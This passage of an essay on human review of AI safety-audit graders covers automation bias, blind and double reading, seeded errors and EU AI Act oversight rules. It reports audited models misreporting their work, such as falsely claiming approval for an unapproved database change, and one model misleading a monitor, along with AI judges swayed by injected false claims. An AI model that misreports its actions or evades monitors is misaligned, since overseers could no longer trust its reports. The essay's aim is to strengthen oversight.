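Forensic scientists have a more detailed version of judgment-first review. In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method limits revisions of the first analysis and requires the examiner to document them.

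The method addresses circular reasoning, in which an examiner who has seen the suspect's print starts to find its features in the trace. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory then emphasized working in a fixed order more, partly because an official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. The inquiry's finding doesn't show how many errors the fixed order prevents.

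An expanded version sets an order for all of the case information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist should examine the body before reading anything about the death.

For an AI transcript, the least biasing material is probably the record of what the model did. A reviewer could receive the material in this order:

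1. the rules the target had to follow and the log of its actions
2. the messages from the user and other people in the scenario
3. the target's own reasoning and its report to the user
4. the grader's score and justification
5. the summary of the whole audit

In the Petri example, the reviewer would record that the target changed the database in message 34 without prior approval, and only then read the target's claim in message 47 that the manager had agreed. In the PyPI case, the reviewer would first list the systems Mythos 5 had reached, and then read the talk of a simulation, which had misled Anthropic's monitor. Hiding only the grader's score would not protect a human reviewer from being misled by such talk.

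The main difficulty is that people may need the context they are not allowed to see. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the research, it is unclear how investigators could apply the expanded method in practice. A log of database commands may make no sense without the conversation around it, and a reviewer may need to see the target model's reasoning to tell whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. The method is therefore better suited to establishing what the model did than to judging how concerning it was.

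The evidence for hiding numerical scores is more direct. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants in simulated police searches compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They judged a face as more similar when told that the software had given it a higher similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. Similarly, in the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's labels accepted many that people working unaided did not choose.

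### A second reader who cannot see the first verdict

Many European breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and a third, the arbiter, may settle disagreements. The second reader can see the first reader's decision in some clinics but not in others. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared the two arrangements using records of about 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second reader was more likely to recall her too if they could see that decision.

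Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. A likely reason is that all disagreements in this trial went to arbitration. If the second reader copied a mistaken recall, there was no disagreement, so the arbiter never saw the case.

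*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which readers who could not see each other's decisions recalled more women for further tests and found more cancers. It also reports that arbitrating disagreements reduces recalls and causes few cancers to be missed. The effect of independent reading therefore depends on how a programme handles disagreements. If either reader can trigger a recall, two independent readers will produce more recalls than one, including more false alarms.

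In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see those decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second reading raised the number of cancers found by 13%, but it also added 530 false alarms and took about 1,200 extra readings for each extra cancer. At half an hour per transcript, 1,200 extra readings would take 600 hours.

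A safety team could rarely have a second person read every transcript, but could use second readers where a miss would matter most. In the English mammogram data, the clearest copying involved recalls, but a safety team should worry more about a second reader who copies an all-clear. The comparison with mammography holds only if both reviewers read the original transcript, since both mammogram readers see the original image.

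### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help a reviewer find the right passage without judging it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People recruited online checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of about 70 people saw different parts of this output, or none.

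The comparison covered 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. Showing people only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when its hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 62% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only version that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

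People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together did best when the assistant was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people, even though the scores were fairly accurate. Google DeepMind had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI.

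Showing people arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" side by side neither helped nor hurt, and they may have ignored both. Recchia and colleagues had also found no clear gain in overall accuracy.

In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations alone no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. Skilled safety reviewers may therefore gain little from such help, and seeing a verdict may reduce their accuracy more.

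Selected evidence can also mislead reviewers. The Petri grader's citation of message 20 would do so even if the score weren't shown beside it. A safer tool would list all database changes, requests for approval and claims that approval was received, so the reviewer would see messages 20, 34 and 47 together. This design is an inference from the fact-checking results, and it works only if the developer knows what kinds of passage to look for.

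#### Explanations and heatmaps

Explaining AI suggestions to reviewers has not worked well in mammography. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms, with a suggested rating for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Some could also see a heatmap of suspicious areas, and some a chart of the features behind the suggestion, but neither made a significant difference.

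The radiologists had to click a button to see a suggestion, much like one of the forcing groups in the meal experiment. They clicked it in 84% of cases, so making the AI's answer optional may change little when people are curious. The study's seven groups averaged only 13 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. One of the radiologists' colleagues drew the heatmaps by hand, and a real system's heatmaps might have been more or less informative.

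In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, an explanation helped when it showed a wrong route crossing a wall. An explanation of a safety score would need to make mistakes similarly easy to see. For example, the grader could be asked to complete the sentence "The manager approved this change in message __." If there were no such message, a reviewer could see at once that the grader had nothing to put in the blank.

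#### Reviewing only what the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues also used the AI assistant's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. The assistant alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When people judged the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people had the quotations. Several people rated each sentence, and the majority decided.

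Having people review only the AI's uncertain verdicts uses their time efficiently, but it leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them, more than half, were among the 1,638 sentences that no person would check. A safety team using this procedure would miss a transcript that the grader confidently misread, so it would still need to have people check a sample of the confident verdicts.

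### Warnings

Telling reviewers that the AI can be wrong is easy but seems to achieve little. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the limitations of medical AI, others a video about its strengths, and others a video about both. Error rates did not differ significantly among these three groups and a fourth that saw no video, but the groups were small.

Larger experiments suggest the same thing, though they didn't test warnings directly. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind saw several notices that the assistant's claims and evidence could be misleading, but many still followed its wrong verdicts. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could err. Neither experiment had a comparison group without warnings, so we can't tell whether the warnings helped slightly.

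General warnings may fail partly because they don't tell people which answers to doubt. A specific warning, such as "this grader often accepts false claims of permission", would give the reviewer something to look for. This is a reasonable guess from how people learn a machine's weaknesses, but none of these experiments tested it.

### A second AI as a check

A developer could have a second AI check the grader's work before a person sees it. This is inexpensive, and the second AI can read every transcript. But the grader's verdict may bias the second AI much as it biases people.

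*Grounded but Not Immune* tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added one false sentence stating that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of otherwise correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

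When two Claude models acting as judges changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, in about 70% of cases they had investigated properly and stated the right conclusion, then adopted the expert's verdict anyway. Many participants in the heart-sound study did something similar. More investigation did not help. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in the runs where they investigated longest.

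The researchers also told one Claude judge not to defer to earlier reviews. This cut the share of correct verdicts the judge reversed from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts the judge corrected from 30% to 12%. A simpler remedy is to leave the first verdict out of the second AI's instructions. This also gives up the useful corrections that an earlier verdict can prompt, but it keeps the second check independent, and a person can compare the two verdicts later.

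The second AI may do better with narrow questions. Liu and Gao found that one model disputed false alarms about computer code in 80% of its answers but disputed false assurances in only 28%. When they asked the same model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognise most of them but usually hadn't checked.

Liu and Gao then gave the model a list of the claims it had refuted and had it audit the code. In a test on new examples, the share of flaws it found despite false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could be due to chance. Having the model commit to a verdict before seeing the tool's claims helped little, and an instruction that had worked well at first failed on new examples.

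A developer who uses a second AI to check a grader's score could ask it, "Does any message before 34 contain the manager's approval?" instead of "Do you agree with this score?" A person can more easily spot a wrong answer to the narrower question, but the second AI may still miss the same things as the grader.

### A review procedure for one audit

Suppose a developer has 3,000 transcripts from an audit of whether a model misreports its own work, and the grader flags 60 of them. The developer knows from past errors that this grader tends to accept false claims of permission. The audited model claims to have permission in 150 of the 2,940 unflagged transcripts.

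A second AI first looks for the approval behind each of those 150 claims, without seeing the grader's scores. A coordinator who does not review any transcripts then collects 120 of them: the 60 flagged ones, 30 in which the second AI found no approval, and 30 chosen at random from the other unflagged ones. The reviewers get them in random order, without scores.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
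| A second AI checks each claim of permission | Experiments on code by Liu and Gao, with a clear gain for one of two models |
| The coordinator hides the grader's scores and mixes flagged and unflagged transcripts | Experiments on face matching and labelling support hiding scores; mixing is a precaution that follows from it |
| The reviewer reads the log of actions before the target's own account | Analogy with forensic science |
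| A search tool lists every relevant passage without a verdict | Fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, though the benefit disappeared with practice |
| The reviewer records a verdict, which stays on file | Mixed evidence on judging first; the heart-sound trial suggests keeping the first verdict |
| A second person rereads some transcripts that the grader and first reviewer both cleared, without seeing either verdict | Analogy with large studies of mammography |
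| A third person settles every disagreement, without knowing who gave which verdict | Analogy with arbitration in mammography; hiding the source is a precaution |
| The person who signs reads the disagreements before the summary | Analogy with forensic science |

At half an hour per transcript, the first reading takes 60 hours. Rereading 30 cleared transcripts takes another 15, and settling 20 disagreements takes 10. The total is 85 hours, against 30 for reading only the 60 flagged transcripts. If the developer can't spare that much time, it could drop the rereading first, because it finds few problems per hour when problems are rare. The developer should still hide the scores, since that takes almost no time.

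The transcript with the false claim in message 47 has a score of 2, so it is unflagged. A random sample of 30 would include it about 1% of the time. If the second AI recognised false claims of permission as often as Liu and Gao's model recognised false assurances about code, it would pick out this transcript about three times in four. The reviewer would then note the unapproved change in message 34, read the false claim in message 47 and record that the target had misreported its work. After seeing the grader's score of 2, the reviewer might lose confidence and want to change the verdict, but the disagreement would still go to a third person.

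## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still judge for themselves?

A developer that adopts such a procedure still has to test whether its reviewers catch the grader's errors, because records of past approvals can't show this. The most direct test is to plant wrong verdicts among real cases and count how many the reviewers correct, but a reliable count takes dozens of planted cases.

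High agreement with the grader doesn't show that reviewers judge for themselves, because reviewers who simply defer to it also agree with it. A rise in agreement can come from either more deference or a better grader. Suppose 5% of a grader's verdicts are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of those and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones agrees with the grader 94% of the time. If this reviewer starts to copy the verdict on every second transcript, agreement rises to 97%. Agreement would also rise to 97% if the reviewer stayed as careful as before and the grader's error rate fell to about 1%.

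Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that proving automation bias usually requires many decisions and knowledge of what the right decisions would have been. An organisation can get both by using seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong AI verdict placed among real ones.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested their staff in a similar way for more than 20 years. Software called threat image projection inserts an old X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who misses it soon gets a message about the miss. A screener who raises the alarm learns whether the software had inserted an image.

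Besides measuring performance, the false threats make threats less rare and give screeners feedback that real luggage almost never provides. According to *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018), they also increase screeners' attention and motivation. It is harder to establish whether screeners then find more real weapons, because real ones turn up so seldom. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues provided some laboratory support in 2007, when they reported that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report the rare targets that followed. Because this lowers the threshold for reporting a target, it probably adds false alarms as well.

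False threats are useful only if they look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes several giveaways. An inserted object may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or to float at an angle above a laptop lying flat. A screener who learned these signs would do well on the test without being any better at finding real weapons.

### Wrong verdicts among real transcripts

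A safety team could do the same with an AI grader's verdicts. A coordinator would take a transcript whose correct verdict the team has established, attach a wrong score and justification, and put it in a reviewer's queue. The coordinator could use the transcript with the invented approval in message 47, with its score of 2 and its citation of message 20. This would be one form of the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues list as a remedy.

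The seeded cases should include both good transcripts wrongly flagged and bad ones wrongly cleared. The team also needs cases where the verdict is known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override it.

It is difficult to write convincing wrong verdicts to plant among the ones reviewers check. If a colleague makes up the justification, reviewers may notice the change of style. The AI grader could generate the justification instead, but it may be more or less persuasive than the ones it produces for its real mistakes. Real mistakes are the most realistic verdicts to plant, but the team only has the ones somebody caught. Those were probably easier to catch, so the reviewers' catch rate on them is likely to overstate how often they catch the grader's mistakes in general.

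Reviewers may also recognise a seed because it involves an older model or because colleagues once discussed it. After each batch, the coordinator can ask reviewers which cases they think were seeds. If they guess much better than chance, the team should stop trusting the catch rate. The share of seeds should also stay low, because reviewers in a drill where every second verdict is wrong would soon look harder than usual.

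Another danger is that seeds get counted as real results. An airport screener learns at once that a bomb was fictional, but a planted false verdict could stay in a database for months. Suppose the coordinator plants ten transcripts of misreporting by an older model, and the reviewers catch eight. If nobody removes the seeds, the new model's system card could include eight cases of the older model's misconduct and two false all-clears. The coordinator should keep a separate list of seeds and remove them before anyone counts the results, and a second person should confirm the removal before sign-off. The team must also keep seeds out of the grader's training data, where they would teach it the wrong verdicts.

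It would be worse if a reviewer found real sabotage, assumed it was a seed and moved on. Reviewers should report every case the same way, and only the coordinator should decide whether it was a seed.

### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

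[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 of 30, the interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%.

That is precise enough for some purposes. In the earlier break-even table, a reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of correct verdicts must catch more than 45% of the grader's errors if the grader is wrong 10% of the time, and more than 95% if it is wrong 5% of the time. This reviewer almost certainly meets the first requirement and fails the second.

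It takes more seeds to detect a decline. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of noticing that the catch rate has fallen from a to b, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none. The number of seeds it needs in each period is about

7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the team needs about 80 seeds in each period. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290. With 30 seeds in each period, the team would miss even the larger fall more than half the time.

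If a coordinator added eight seeds to the 120 transcripts of the audit described earlier, collecting 80 results would take ten such audits and 40 hours of extra reading. Pooling the results of several reviewers is quicker than waiting for 80 from each. Researchers who studied threat image projection also recommend combining a lot of data before judging an individual screener. But a pooled rate can hide one reviewer who has stopped reading. Five people's answers to the same 16 seeds also amount to fewer than 80 independent tests, because several reviewers will miss the same hard seed.

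### Blind review of a random sample

Seeds only test for kinds of error that the team already knows about. To find others, the team can have a second person judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing the grader's verdict or the first reviewer's.

The second person can be wrong too. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes an automated gate that decides whether a new version of a marketing chatbot is fit for release. Two people judged 60 of the chatbot's test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed on 50 of the 60, or 83.3%. But both accepted most of the answers, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

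kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two evaluators, it was 0.359.

The published figures imply that one evaluator rejected 12 answers, the other rejected six, and both rejected only four of the same ones. If the first evaluator was right about every answer, the second caught only a third of the bad ones, and if the second was right, the first caught two-thirds. A safety reviewer's measured catch rate could depend just as heavily on whose judgment the team treats as correct.

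The study had only two evaluators and one chatbot, and its figures apply better to scores for "concerning" behaviour than to factual findings.

Disagreement with a machine can be misleading too. The two people agreed with the gate on only 63% to 67% of the cases, partly because the gate had rejected 16 of the 60 for slow responses, and the text didn't show response times. A reviewer and a grader may similarly disagree because they are assessing different things.

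A safety team can make its reference more reliable by having two people reread each sampled transcript and discuss their differences. It can also measure the grader's influence without knowing the right answers, by hiding the grader's verdict on a random half of the transcripts. Suppose reviewers reach the same verdict as the grader on 97% of transcripts when they can see its verdict, and on 88% when they can't. The gap would be good evidence that the verdict influences them. By the formula above, the team would need about 130 transcripts in each half to reliably detect a gap this large. The team would still need the seeds to tell whether the influence is harmful, since the grader may be correcting the reviewers' mistakes.

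### Practice, rotation and workload

Reviewing some transcripts without AI gives people practice and gives the team a baseline. The evidence that experts lose skill is mixed, but a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, who tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator, suggests which skills are most at risk. With the automation off, the pilots still handled the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Following an agent's actions through a long log is closer to those mental tasks than to handling the controls. The study did not test whether regular practice prevents the problem.

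Comparing a reviewer's results with and without AI can also help the team choose a remedy. The rates below are invented.

| Bad transcripts recognised without AI | Bad transcripts recognised despite a false all-clear | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | The reviewer judges independently |
| 80% | 40%, and the reviewer rarely opened the transcript | Complacency |
| 80% | 40%, although the reviewer read the transcript | Automation bias |
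| 40% | 40% | Too little skill, or unusually hard cases |

There is less evidence on rotating reviewers between graders or subjects. Rotation may break a habit of approving, but it also wastes what reviewers have learned about their old grader's mistakes. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners under high workload found 2% fewer fake threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster. The breast-screening experts in England found as many cancers late in a long session as early on. A safety team can't base a time limit on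 either result, but it could compare its own catch rates early and late in the day.

### Accountability

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students using an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who instead holds reviewers accountable for the number of transcripts they clear can't count on the same benefit.

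*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable.

Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who were held accountable did not do significantly better than the others. Many pilots may already feel responsible for their flying, which would leave little room for improvement, and the same could be true of safety reviewers. In an experiment on hiring software, telling people about the software's errors made them check more, but telling them about their responsibility did not.

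Holding people accountable for results may motivate them more than reminders do. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for being right forecast more accurately than those held accountable for reasoning well, and the gap grew over time. Safety reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, but seeded findings with known answers would let an organisation hold them accountable for accuracy.

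Those results should include the false override rate. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can make people discount AI output too much. A target for catching errors gives reviewers a reason to do this.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is the only psychological bias in the Act. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to enable the people who oversee it to disregard or reverse its output, and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output.

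Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak measure, since general warnings seem to achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to include a notice, and argue that the law should instead demand measures that work. They also point out that Article 14 places this duty on the provider, while the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and other causes of the bias.

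The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to blind second review is its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for the police and border control.

None of these rules applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

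Even then, Article 14 is unlikely to cover the people who check safety findings. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit among its examples of high-risk uses, but not testing other AI models. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool, Article 14 will apply to the oversight of that tool but not to the earlier tests of the model.

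Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Article 55 does not mention automation bias or set a standard for the people who check the results. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The Act does not cover models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

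### Can oversight rules do harm?

Requiring human oversight could make matters worse. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. A reviewer's signature on a safety finding could have the same effect. The public would hear that a person had checked the finding, and the developer could blame the reviewer if it proved false.

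In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* argues that if an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80%, it is hard to see how the doctors would know when to overrule it. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), from European data protection officials, similarly lists among its "wrong assumptions" the beliefs that human operators know what to do and are able to do it.

The best reply to Green is that his evidence counts only against untested oversight. He would let an agency rely on human oversight if the agency had evidence that it works and the public had approved the agency's plans. Seeded errors and blind review could provide that evidence. A reviewer who is less accurate than the grader can still catch some of its errors if the two make different mistakes. A government agency can often decide cases without an algorithm, but a developer without AI graders would have to leave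 most of its transcripts unread.

This reply holds only if the developer publishes its reviewers' results, including poor ones. A developer that chooses its own seeds could also make them easy. An outside evaluator such as METR could choose them instead and report the catch rate and false override rate alongside the finding.
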